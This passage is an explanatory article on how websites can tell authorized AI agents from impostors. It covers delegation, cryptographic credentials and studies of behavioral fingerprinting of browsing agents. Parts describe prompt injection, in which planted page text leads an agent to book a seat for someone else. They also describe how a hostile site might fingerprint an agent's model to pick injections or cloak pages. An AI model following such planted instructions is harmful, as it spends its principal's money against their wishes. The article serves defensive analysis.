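# Telling Authorized AI Agents from Impostors: Behavioral Detection and Cryptographic Delegation

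## What makes one agent a delegate and another an impostor?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task for someone. People now use agents to research products, hunt for deals and pay for things. A website that receives a request from an agent has to decide whether the agent is acting for someone entitled to make it. The website can watch how the agent behaves, or it can ask for cryptographic proof that a particular person or company authorized the request. Judging by behavior is difficult because honest and dishonest people can run equally capable models, and often run the same one.

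### One flight, at most 400 euros

Suppose Ana has an airline account with a saved payment card. She tells an agent to buy her one flight for at most 400 euros, and goes to bed. Later, the airline's website receives a request to book a seat on her account.

The airline cannot see everything behind that request. One part is the model, the trained network that takes in text and screenshots and outputs the next step. A model cannot click a button by itself, so the harness, the software around it, turns its output into clicks, keystrokes and requests. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a guide from the AI model host Hugging Face, describes the harness as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering post from Claude's maker, Anthropic, uses "agent" to mean the harness and the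 model working together. By that definition, the same model in a different harness is a different agent, and it may well click and scroll differently.

Ana is the principal, the person the agent acts for. The operator is whoever runs the agent. If Ana uses a commercial assistant, the operator is the company that provides it. If she runs free software on her own laptop, she is both operator and principal. The airline is the service, the party that must accept or refuse the request. An agent is an authorized delegate if its principal has the right to make the request and has permitted the agent to make it. An impostor presents itself as a delegate without that permission.

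### Four questions the airline might ask

For years, websites have used puzzles and bot filters to check whether a visitor is software. The answer is less useful now, because Ana's agent and a thief's agent are both software. It can also be hard to get, partly because people commonly give agents their own passwords. *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observes that companies may struggle to tell an agent from a human customer, especially when the agent has the customer's password.

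*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "identity" for an agent. A model's identity lies in its weights (the numbers that training produced), its architecture and its training history, so two deployments of the same weights share that identity even when they behave differently. A configured agent, with its standing instructions and tools, has its own identity, and so does each running copy of it. A single configuration can run as thousands of copies at once. An airline that correctly identifies the model and the product has therefore narrowed the sender down to everyone who uses that product.

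Authentication establishes who sent the request. The *Glossary* in NIST's digital identity guidelines defines it as a process in which a claimant proves possession and control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a key. With agents, "who" can mean the company running the agent or the customer it acts for. The airline might confirm that the request came from a well-known AI company's servers and still not know which of that company's customers wanted the flight.

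Before charging Ana's card, the airline most needs to know whether the act was permitted, which is a question of authorization. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, similarly distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority that passes to the agent. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for the action. They don't list the make of the model, though their scheme can include such information as an extra.

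None of the four questions covers intent, meaning what the sender is trying to bring about. Ana may want to get to a wedding, but the airline sees only a seat, a date and a card. Otsuka and colleagues list checking intent as one of five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and they put identification, authentication, authorization and hijacking under separate headings. They limit the project, for now, to agents inside an enterprise and leave for later the outside agents from untrusted sources, which are the kind an airline with a public website faces.

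### Two copies of one program

Suppose Ana starts an agent and gives it an instruction. A stranger who has her password starts another copy, with the same model, harness and settings, and types in the same instruction. The two copies may send the airline identical requests, yet the first is a delegate and the second is an impostor. Inspecting the programs would not reveal which is which, because the difference is whether Ana authorized the agent.

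An agent can also lose its authorization without changing in any way. Ana allowed one flight. Once the agent has bought it, it has no permission to make the same request again, and it never had permission to request a fare of 401 euros. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes a formal framework for such permissions and treats delegation as a contractual relationship that fixes who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. One check at login is therefore not enough, and the framework requires checking every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited at the time of the request.

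An agent's conduct can be a clue to whether it acts for Ana, but it isn't what makes the agent her delegate. A thief wants different things than Ana does, and the difference will often show. The thief's agent might book a seat for a stranger on a flight that leaves in three hours. But Ana might make the same booking to send her nephew home in an emergency, so an airline that relies on such signs is guessing from the purchase whether she gave permission.

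### Four bad cases

The airline can go wrong in at least four ways, and a defense against one may do nothing about another.

1. An agent with no permission. It asks to book on Ana's account and presents itself as hers, but she asked for nothing, and it has only its own word to offer.
2. An agent with a stolen credential. A credential is data that a service can check to establish an identity or a permission. Here the agent presents Ana's real password, or a real token that her own agent left lying about, and a thief sent it.
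3. Ana's real agent under an outsider's control. While comparing fares, the agent opens a page on which somebody has planted text telling it to book a seat for a different passenger, and it does so. The name for this attack is prompt injection.
4. A properly credentialed agent with a dishonest principal. A customer opens an account, gives an agent valid permission and has it buy a ticket, meaning all along to tell the card company that the purchase was a fraud.

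Case 1 is the easiest to deal with, at least in principle, because the airline can insist on proof. An agent's own report is poor evidence. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the database holds a reservation. The airline should likewise verify an agent's claim that it works for Ana.

In case 2 the airline does ask for proof, but the wrong party provides it. There are many credentials an impostor could use. NIST says that tokens and API keys (long passwords that one program uses with another) often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own. When several agents share a key, the service cannot tell which of them used it.

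Case 3 is harder to classify. The agent is Ana's and holds the credential legitimately. Whether the booking was authorized depends on how she worded the permission. If she specified only one flight for at most 400 euros, the permission covers a 390-euro seat for a stranger, even though she didn't want that. If she had named the passenger, the airline could have refused the booking. Identifying the model wouldn't help in either of these two cases because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, an attacker can steal a credential or inject an instruction without changing the model.

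Case 4 contains no impostor. The customer matches the account record and did permit the purchase, so authentication and authorization both succeed, and only the intent is bad. Airlines and shops had this problem long before agents, but an agent lets one dishonest customer make many more attempts in an afternoon.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

Cryptographic proof relies on a pair of keys, very large numbers that a program generates together. Ana's software keeps one, the secret key, and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. The software uses the secret key and a message to compute another number, the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check that they match, and in practice nobody should be able to produce a matching signature without the secret key. If Ana signs "one flight, at most 400 euros" and someone along the way changes 400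 to 900, the check fails.

A signature can also settle arguments afterwards. Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023) explain in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US federal standard, that the recipient can show it to a third party as evidence that the claimed signatory produced it. An airline could use this evidence in a dispute over a charge.

NIST notes that signatures do not keep a message confidential or prevent replay. Anyone who copies Ana's signed message can send it again, and it will pass the check again. A common remedy for replay is a challenge, where the airline sends a new random number and the other side must combine it with the secret key to produce the answer, so an old recording won't work. A public key is also just a number and doesn't include its owner's name. The airline needs some reason to believe that the key belongs to Ana, either from its own records or from an issuer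 it trusts.

A token is data that a service or login provider issues, usually after a login, and that software sends with later requests in place of a password. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, like a cinema ticket. A key-bound token works only if the sender also proves that it holds a particular secret key, so a thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the key.

Tokens can also carry limits. South and colleagues illustrate the need for them with a flight purchase. A traveler could paste her card number into the agent's instructions and ask it to respect a budget, but the budget holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody tricks it. They propose that the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit, while the agent presents a user-signed permission that can expire.

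### What an agent does and what it holds

A signature check either passes or fails, whereas a pattern of clicks can only be more typical of one sender than of another. NIST's glossary counts typing speed, keystroke cadence and mouse movement among biometrics, the automated recognition of individuals. With people, the method can rely on a body that changes little from day to day. Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents have nothing comparably stable. The same model can respond differently to the same input, and a configuration change can alter its behavior after a service has recorded what is normal. They may be too pessimistic, since a varying pattern can still be recognizable. How much a website can learn from an agent's clicks is an empirical question.

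Possession of a key has a different weakness, since it shows that the key was used but not who used it or for what purpose. NIST's *Session Management*, from the same guidelines, forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present. In Ana's case, the user is asleep. The document also ranks the two kinds of evidence. Services must base the continuity of a logged-in session on possession of a secret, and they may also monitor the session's characteristics for signs of fraud to reduce risk.

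The ranking makes sense for cases 1 and 2, because requiring a valid key stops both an agent that has none and a thief who took a token but not the key bound to it. In cases 3 and 4, the key check correctly passes because the right key is where it should be. These cases can be detected, if at all, from the content of the request or from what the agent does before and after it.

### The airline's own consent

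Ana's permission determines what her agent may do for her, but not whether the airline will deal with an agent. In November 2026, United Airlines announced a ban on AI agents making reservations for travelers, citing security risks and possible violations of federal rules (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, 2026). The summary in Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) describes the ban as applying to "unauthorized third-party" agents. Here "unauthorized" means not authorized by the airline, and a traveler's signed permission would not provide that authorization.

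U.S. courts have not settled how far the law supports such a refusal. In March 2026, a district court barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, an appeals court vacated that order in August. The court reasoned that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers under anti-hacking law, but it left open other claims, such as breach of Amazon's terms of service.

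## What can a website learn from how an agent behaves?

An airline that wants to block some or all agents first has to detect them, and many agents don't identify themselves. A website can look for a browser fingerprint, which is a pattern in what the browser and device report, such as screen size and fonts, or a behavioral fingerprint, which is a pattern in how the visitor types, scrolls, points and pauses. Five studies from 2026 measured how well such fingerprints identify web agents. Some scores reach 100%, but the scores are for different tasks, and none of the studies tested whether an agent had permission to use the site.

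### What the page records

A web page can include a JavaScript program that runs in the visitor's browser. Whenever something happens on the page, the browser passes this program a short record called an event. Pressing and releasing a key produces a keydown event and then a keyup event. Moving a mouse produces a long stream of mousemove events, and a click adds a mousedown and a mouseup. Scrolling, pasting and changing a form field also produce their own events. The program records the time of each event to the millisecond and sends the list to the website, without showing the visitor any of this.

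Suppose Ana's agent types a passenger's name into the airline's form. The list might show one key going down, coming up 11 milliseconds later, and the next key going down about 10 milliseconds after that. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of seven browsing agents, found that people's keystrokes take much longer and vary much more, and that people often press the next key before releasing the last one.

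Sessions differ in length, so researchers reduce each one to a fixed set of numbers, called features. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) uses 41 features, including the average pause between events, the time before the first action, the share of clicks in the top quarter of the window, and how far down a page the visitor scrolled before leaving it.

To build the browser fingerprint, the same program reads the screen resolution, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores from the browser. Before the page loads, the web server also receives the visitor's internet address and the opening message of the encrypted connection, which lists the encryption methods the visitor's software supports. The methods listed and their order vary by software.

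An agent that runs on its maker's servers often has a conspicuous browser fingerprint. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Wang and colleagues recorded the same values on a different test site. An agent on Ana's laptop uses her internet address and may use her everyday browser. Fayolle and colleagues found such local agents considerably harder to identify.

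### From events to a verdict

A classifier is a program that sorts sessions into classes. To build one, researchers collect sessions from known sources and label each one with its source. A training procedure then looks for rules that reproduce the labels. Most of the classifiers in these studies combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the average gap between keystrokes under 20 milliseconds?" Training picks the questions and the cut-offs. The researchers then test the finished classifier on sessions they kept out of training, which in *FP-Agent* were a fifth of the total.

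The usual score is F1, which combines two simpler ones. Suppose the test sessions include 100 by Skyvern, an open-source browsing agent, and the classifier puts the label "Skyvern" on 90 sessions, 72 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its Skyvern labels that are right, is 72/90, or 0.80. Its recall, the share of Skyvern sessions that it finds, is 72/100, or 0.72. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

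which here gives 0.76. A perfect classifier scores 1. With several classes, researchers often compute F1 for each class and take the average, the macro-F1.

Recall alone can mislead badly. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) report a classifier that used a single feature, the straightness of the cursor's path, and caught every agent because it had learned to label every visitor an agent. Humans, bots and agents were equally common in the data, so its precision was 0.33 and its macro-F1 was only 0.17.

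### Person, bot or agent

Many websites already run a bot detector, and most of these detectors sort visitors into two classes, human and bot. Choudhary and colleagues tested how such detectors classify AI agents. They trained four detectors on 5,000 sessions, some from people solving CAPTCHA puzzles and some from simulated bots, then ran them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude operated a Chrome browser. A simple neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, a more elaborate network 34.5%, and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) 30.0%. The fourth detector, built with the decision-tree method XGBoost, classified none as human.

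The detectors had no class for agents and had not been trained on any, so they labeled each agent session as human or bot, whichever it resembled more. The researchers considered even XGBoost's perfect result partly luck, because the model relied on incidental gaps such as missing scroll events. A detector that labels every agent a bot is also of limited use to an airline that wants to serve agents and block scrapers. When the team added a third class for agents and retrained, three kinds of classifier identified every agent session in all 30 test runs.

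The researchers had expected to detect agents by the rhythm of a language model, which pauses to work out its next step and then acts in a burst. They built four features to capture that rhythm, but none proved necessary. They removed features one by one for as long as the classifier still caught every agent, which left two: the number of mousemove events per second and the variation in how long the mouse button stayed down.

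Both come from Playwright, the software library Claude used to control the browser. A hand on a mouse produces a continuous stream of positions and holds the button for a slightly different time at each click, whereas Playwright issues a click as a command. The detector therefore recognizes the software that delivers the clicks, and it might well react the same way to a plain script that used Playwright without a language model.

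The perfect scores warrant caution because all the agent sessions came from one model and one library. The tasks also differed, since the people solved puzzles with a mouse while the agents filled in forms and read pages. Agent detection stayed perfect without any of the features tied to the task, which is reassuring. But the human sessions came from a separate public dataset, and a classifier can use differences in how two groups of researchers recorded their data to tell the sessions apart.

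*FP-Agent* offers a cleaner comparison, because people and agents used the same pages with the same recording program. Pointer movement again differed clearly, with agents' pointers jumping straight to each click target and people's pointers traveling across the screen.

### Which product

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They ran each of seven agents 1,000 times. Five were commercial products (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus) and two were open source (Browser Use and Skyvern). Fifty-six students also did the tasks on their own computers. A classifier given only browser fingerprints reached an F1 of about 0.8, and one given only behavior reached 0.999.

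Browser fingerprints did worse mainly because agents shared them. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all reported the same fingerprint on the researchers' Mac, and the classifier attributed it to Atlas, which had produced it most often. The usefulness of browser fingerprints seems to depend on the setup. Fayolle and colleagues got an F1 of 0.931 from browser fingerprints alone, and 0.993 after adding internet addresses and encryption details. Four of their six agents were also in *FP-Agent*, but Fayolle and colleagues used different machines and recorded different attributes.

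Several of the behavioral signals can be traced to the harness's code. When Skyvern enters a long text, its code inserts everything except the last 20 characters at once, then types those 20 at intervals of 10 milliseconds, close to the 9.5 that Wang and colleagues measured. Browser Use's code clears each text field before filling it, which triggers an extra change event. In the flight task, the page recorded about twice as many change events for Browser Use as for the other agents. Skyvern also scrolls with a Playwright function that brings an item into view instantly, so its scrolls took no time and ended at the same few positions across sessions. Because programmers wrote these behaviors into the harness, switching the language model would probably not change them.

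An agent's measured timing doesn't always match its code exactly. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the page recorded gaps of about 5 milliseconds and holds of about 10. The researchers think the browser falls behind and then processes the waiting events together. A website should therefore learn an agent's patterns from recorded sessions, not from its source code.

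The researchers could only observe how the closed products behave. ChatGPT Agent pastes text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reports a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Claude for Chrome fills a field all at once unless the user tells it to type. When it types, it holds each key, and pauses between keys, for less than a millisecond.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, found a Claude agent that pressed keys one at a time without being asked to, because it ran in a different harness. They combined four layers of evidence: the timing of requests, how the encrypted connection was opened, the headers that a browser sends with each request, and behavior on the page. Six agents each took a fixed tour of seven pages 30 times. Some pages held small traps, such as a button that appears only when the pointer passes over a panel. Thirty people took the same tour, and three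 traditional web crawlers explored the site 30 times each.

The classifier identified every agent and every person correctly from behavior alone, and also from all four layers together. Its accuracy was 85.7% from timing alone, 82.0% from headers alone and 76.7% from the encrypted connection alone. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had almost identical network traces, and the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from headers alone or encryption details alone (an F1 of zero). It could tell the three apart by their keystrokes and pointer movements.

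Three of the six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The classifier told them apart perfectly, so it must have relied mostly on differences in their harnesses and host computers.

The 100% figure comes from one website, one set of instructions and 30 runs per agent. Four of the agents skipped the last task in every run, and the features included which pages a session had visited, so skipping the task could help identify those agents. An airline can't count on having such a clue. *FP-Agent* includes a direct test of how well such patterns carry over to new pages. When Wang and colleagues trained their behavioral classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints, which don't change with the task, raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97.

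Behavioral detection also takes time. After a visitor's first three requests, Kang and colleagues could identify it with an F1 of just over 60%, mostly from network evidence, because little behavior had accumulated. In *FP-Agent*, the behavioral classifier took roughly three minutes to reach its best performance, or one minute with browser fingerprints added. Most of the agents finished a task within three minutes, so an airline that relied on behavior alone might not get its most accurate result until about the time the booking went through.

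Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. They turned on the two AI bot controls in its free plan and sent all seven agents to the test site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six completed their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so it had probably identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but those companies' agents were running on the researchers' machines and kept working.

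The researchers' classifier detected all seven, but the comparison favored it because they had trained it on these agents and this website and didn't test Cloudflare's paid products. The result still gives reason for caution about filters that rely on agents to identify themselves.

### Which model

A product's name doesn't always identify the language model it uses, since some products, such as Browser Use, can run many different models. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran 14 models through the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots and carries out its decisions with Playwright. Every model attempted the same 1,050 tasks, which involved looking up answers on Wikipedia and shopping on Amazon. The researchers stood in for the websites' owners by inserting the recording program into the pages.

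The headline F1 of 0.96 is for one easily recognized model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. Averaged over all 14 models, F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks. That is about ten times the score from guessing, but it leaves many errors. The lowest F1 for a single model was 0.45. Macro-F1 also fell as the number of candidate models grew, from about 0.97 with two models to between 0.74 and 0.78 with 14.

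The classifier relied mostly on timing: how long a model took before its first action, how long it paused between clicks, and how much those pauses varied. Choudhary and colleagues found a model's rhythm unnecessary for separating agents from people, because Playwright's artificial clicks were enough. Every session in the Midscene.js experiment had those clicks, so the classifier needed other differences to tell the models apart.

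A model's speed depends partly on the computers that run it. Lugoloobi and colleagues served three models with two different software packages, and a classifier trained on one package still scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the other. They did not vary the hardware or its location, and either could change the pauses.

Changing the harness lowered scores far more. Six of the models were also run through Browser Use. Macro-F1 was about 0.8 when training and testing used the same harness, but fell to between 0.10 and 0.21 when they used different ones. Random guessing among six models gives about 0.17. Training on traces from both harnesses brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

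Classifiers also did poorly on websites they weren't trained on. One trained on Wikipedia sessions scored only 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon sessions scored 0.26 on Wikipedia. An airline would probably have to collect examples of each model in each common harness on its own site, and model fingerprints bought from someone else might be of little use.

### Agents the classifier has never met

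All the scores so far for products and models assume that the visitor is one of the agents in the training data. This is closed-set recognition, in which the classifier has to pick one of the names it was trained on. An airline faces open-set recognition, in which the right answer may be "none of these", because the visitor may be an agent released last week. A closed-set classifier will give that new agent the name of an older one. *FP-Agent* notes that its system is closed-set.

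Lugoloobi and colleagues tested the open-set problem by leaving each of their 14 models out of training in turn and measuring how well the classifier separated that model's sessions from the rest. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen session from the omitted model gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen session from a known model. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

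Most models scored above 0.60, many only slightly. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 0.84 on one set of questions. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets of tasks, below the 0.5 expected by chance. When the classifier had not been trained on this model, it tended to rate the model's sessions as more familiar than those of models it had been trained on.

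In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) got better results in a more controlled setting. They studied coding agents, which edit and test software, and gave 24 models three pairs of programming exercises designed to bring out differences in how they check their work and recover from failures. With separate reference data for each of three harnesses, they identified known models correctly 91% to 99% of the time. When they added unregistered models from the same families, balanced accuracy was about 80%, where chance is 50%. This method would be impractical for a website such as an airline's, because each customer's agent would have to complete six programming exercises before buying a ticket.

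The label "unknown" is therefore weak evidence that an agent is an impostor, and a label that names a known agent may be wrong. Ana's agent could look unfamiliar because its maker updated the harness overnight. Retraining is quick, at about three seconds for 14 models in the Midscene.js experiment, but someone first has to collect labeled sessions from the new agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a website could start collecting them when it sees an unfamiliar trace, which seems better than turning the customer away.

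### The same signals on a hostile website

The owner of a malicious website can run the same recording program as an airline to identify the model behind an agent. Language models differ in which planted instructions they follow, so an attacker who knows the model can choose a prompt injection that has worked on it before. Lugoloobi and colleagues also describe pages built to make a particular model reason at great length, which would run up the bill of whoever pays for the agent. They showed that models can be identified this way but did not carry out the attacks.

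A website can hide such an attack by cloaking, which *A Whole New World* (2025) defines as serving different content depending on the visitor's identity. A security inspector who opened the page in an ordinary browser would see nothing wrong. If Ana's agent visited while comparing fares, the site's owner could wait until the classifier had identified the agent's model with reasonable confidence, then show the agent a page written for it.

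### What the labels meant

A classifier can learn only the distinctions in its labels. The five studies of web agents labeled their sessions as follows.

| Study | What a label named | Classes | Authorized or unauthorized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *FP-Agent* | Human, or an agent product (harness and model together) | Humans and 7 products | Not labeled |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Model, within a known harness | 14 models | Not labeled |
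| Kang and colleagues | Human, crawler, agent product, or harness around a shared model | Humans, 3 crawlers and 6 agents | Not labeled |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Kind of visitor | Human, bot and agent | Not labeled |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Human, browser automation tool, or agent product | Humans, automation tools and 6 agents, some in more than one mode | Not labeled |

In all five studies, the researchers started the agent sessions and wrote the instructions themselves. Every agent was sent by its principal, so the data contain no impostors. *Whose Agent Are You?* takes the airline's question as its title, but its classifier identifies only the agent product. If Skyvern is running on Ana's account, the correct output is "Skyvern" whether Ana or a thief started it.

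## Can behavior separate two agents that run the same model?

A classifier that labels both Ana's agent and a thief's agent "Skyvern" may only need better training labels. The airline could wait for customers to dispute charges, label the disputed sessions "impostor" and the others "delegate", and train a new classifier on them. How well this works depends on how much the two sets of sessions differ. If they differ only slightly, no classifier that judges one session at a time can separate them well, whatever its design and however much training data it has.

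### How far apart the sessions are

Imagine a list of every session that an authorized delegate could produce on the airline's website, down to the last click and pause, with the probability of each. Such a list is a probability distribution, and impostors have one of their own. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far the two differ. For each possible session s, take the gap between its probability among impostors, I(s), and its probability among delegates, D(s). Then add up all the gaps and halve the sum:

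TV = ½ × Σ |I(s) − D(s)|

TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no session could come from both groups. It also equals the largest gap between the two groups' probabilities for any set of sessions. If 50% of delegates and 60% of impostors skip the seat map when they book, and their sessions differ in no other way, TV is 0.1.

Whatever a detector computes internally, it ends up flagging some set of sessions. Its true positive rate is the probability that an impostor's session falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the same probability for a delegate's session. The two cannot differ by more than TV, so

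true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

With a TV of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the airline can catch at most 11% of impostors.

The airline may catch far fewer impostors than the maximum. If the seat map is the only clue, flagging one in fifty of the sessions that skip it would wrongly flag 1% of delegates and catch only 1.2% of impostors. The airline would do better with the same TV if a tenth of impostors did something that no delegate ever does and the rest behaved exactly like delegates. It could then flag every session with that behavior and a random 1% of the others, which would catch 10.9% of impostors, close to the maximum.

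Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and the airline chooses the score at which to raise a flag. AUROC, here the chance that a random impostor's session scores higher than a random delegate's, covers all such choices at once. Averaging the highest possible true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.595, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived this formula in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* to study detectors of AI-written text, but it holds for any two distributions, including distributions of browsing sessions. They also calculated that a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89 to catch 90% of its targets at a false positive rate of 1%.

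A better algorithm can bring a detector closer to these limits but not past them. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that the overlap between two distributions depends on what is observed, not on the classifier. When both sources are equally common, the lowest achievable average error is (1 − TV)/2, which is 45% for a TV of 0.1. The airline would have to observe something else to get a lower error.

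No figure is available for the total variation distance (TV) between delegates and impostors. The five studies of web agents included no impostors, so they can't be used to estimate it. Even with good data, TV would be hard to measure because the number of possible sessions is enormous and any sample covers very few of them. Sadasivan and colleagues had the same difficulty with text, and could compute TV exactly only for a small artificial language.

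### The same model on both sides

A session results from a model and a harness carrying out an instruction under particular circumstances, such as the time of day, the device and the account's history. If Ana and the thief use the same model in the same harness, any TV between delegates and impostors must come from the instructions, the circumstances or both.

By a theorem called the data processing inequality, feeding two sets of inputs through the same process, even a random one, cannot increase the TV between them. If the instructions and circumstances of delegates and impostors have a TV of 0.1, their sessions have a TV of at most 0.1, however many clicks the airline records. If the thief types what Ana would have typed, under the same circumstances, the TV is 0.

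Thieves can easily get the same models as everyone else. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that models anyone can download are approaching the hacking abilities of those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that underground markets sell versions with the safeguards broken. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." Such resellers pass on access to somebody else's model service, so a thief who buys from one may be using the same model as Ana. These reports are about break-ins, not fraudulent bookings, but the same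 models can do both.

Thieves might still favor a particular model, perhaps because it is cheap or rarely refuses requests. A match to that model's fingerprint would then be some evidence of fraud, but it would also count against every honest customer who chose the same model for its price. It would stop working as evidence once thieves changed models.

The airline could also question the agent. Schnell points out that a detector of AI text has only a finished essay to examine, whereas the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game can choose each question in light of the last answer. Well-chosen questions can raise the TV between two respondents, but not between two copies of one model that have the same information, because both copies would give the same range of answers to any riddle or logic problem. A question could separate them only if it concerned something Ana had told her agent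 and the thief didn't know, in which case the airline would be checking a shared secret, which is a credential.

### What people have and copies lack

The airline's problem resembles an older one called masquerade detection, which means detecting that someone is using another person's computer account. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, tested six methods on records of the commands that about 70 people had run on UNIX computers. They chose 50 people as targets and inserted stretches of the other 20 people's commands into the targets' records. Each method learned a target's habits from 5,000 clean commands and then judged later ones in blocks of 100. The analysts didn't know where the intruders' commands were.

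The best methods missed about 70% of the intruders' blocks at a false alarm rate of 1%, and about 30% at a rate of 5%. The researchers concluded that none of the methods could be a system's only defense. They also considered their test a worst case, because the "intruders" were ordinary users doing their own work, so there was no attack behavior to make them easier to detect.

The results are poor for a security system, but they show how much people differ. Catching 70% of intruders' blocks at 5% false alarms means the TV between the users' own blocks and the intruders' is at least 0.65. This is partly because people have personal habits. Almost half of the distinct commands in the training data were each used by only one of the 50 users, although these commands made up just 3% of everything the users ran. The intruders had no bad intentions, but they often stood out because they were different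 people.

Typing rhythm and mouse movement can help an airline distinguish a human customer, Ana, from a thief who knows her password, because the thief types and moves the mouse differently. But if Ana always uses Skyvern, a profile of the typing and scrolling in her sessions mostly describes Skyvern, and the thief's copy of Skyvern will match it. Getting better at recognizing Skyvern will only make the airline more confident in accepting the thief's copy as familiar.

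The profile may retain traces of Ana, such as her usual destinations and what she pays for a seat. An agent that has learned her preferences over several months might show more of them than a new copy would. These traces come from her instructions and history, and the same-model argument does not rule out differences from those sources. But Ana's next trip may differ from her last, and a thief logged in to her account can read her past bookings.

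### Behavioral twins

Employers face a related problem with "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without approval. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied how a company might find unapproved agents on its Windows laptops. They divide what a detector can observe into behavior and identity. Behavior includes which programs start which others and when they connect to the internet. Identity means the names of the software and of the remote services it contacts. Two programs are behavioral twins if they behave the same way but have different identities. A detector that uses only behavior must classify both twins the same way.

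Canale and Soulis tested two behavioral rules that look for programs that have an open encrypted connection and also run commands. In their example, an agent repeatedly contacts a language model and runs commands on a laptop, while its twin is the same script contacting an ordinary web service. Both rules flagged every twin as an agent. The researchers' own detector, which also checked which service the program was contacting, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs.

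The test was small, with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless programs on one workstation, and the behavioral rules were simple. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a detector might do better with richer behavioral data, such as the rhythm at which a language model's answer arrives. That rhythm would help separate an agent from an ordinary script, but it would not separate two agents that get their answers from the same model.

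Their twins are also easier to separate than Ana's agent and the thief's. An employer can tell them apart by looking up the name of the service each program contacts. For the airline, both agents may be copies of Skyvern contacting the same airline, so these names match too. Canale and Soulis note that even for employers, whether a tool is authorized depends on its identity and on company policy, while its behavior may be entirely normal.

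Schnell separates the steps in accusing a student of cheating with AI. An essay may resemble AI writing without being AI writing, a student may have used AI for only part of it, and the rules may have allowed that use. Each step needs its own evidence. The airline similarly needs further evidence to get from "this session looks like Skyvern" to "Ana did not permit this booking". More precise keystroke measurements can help it identify Skyvern, but not determine whether Ana permitted the booking.

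### Many sessions from one sender

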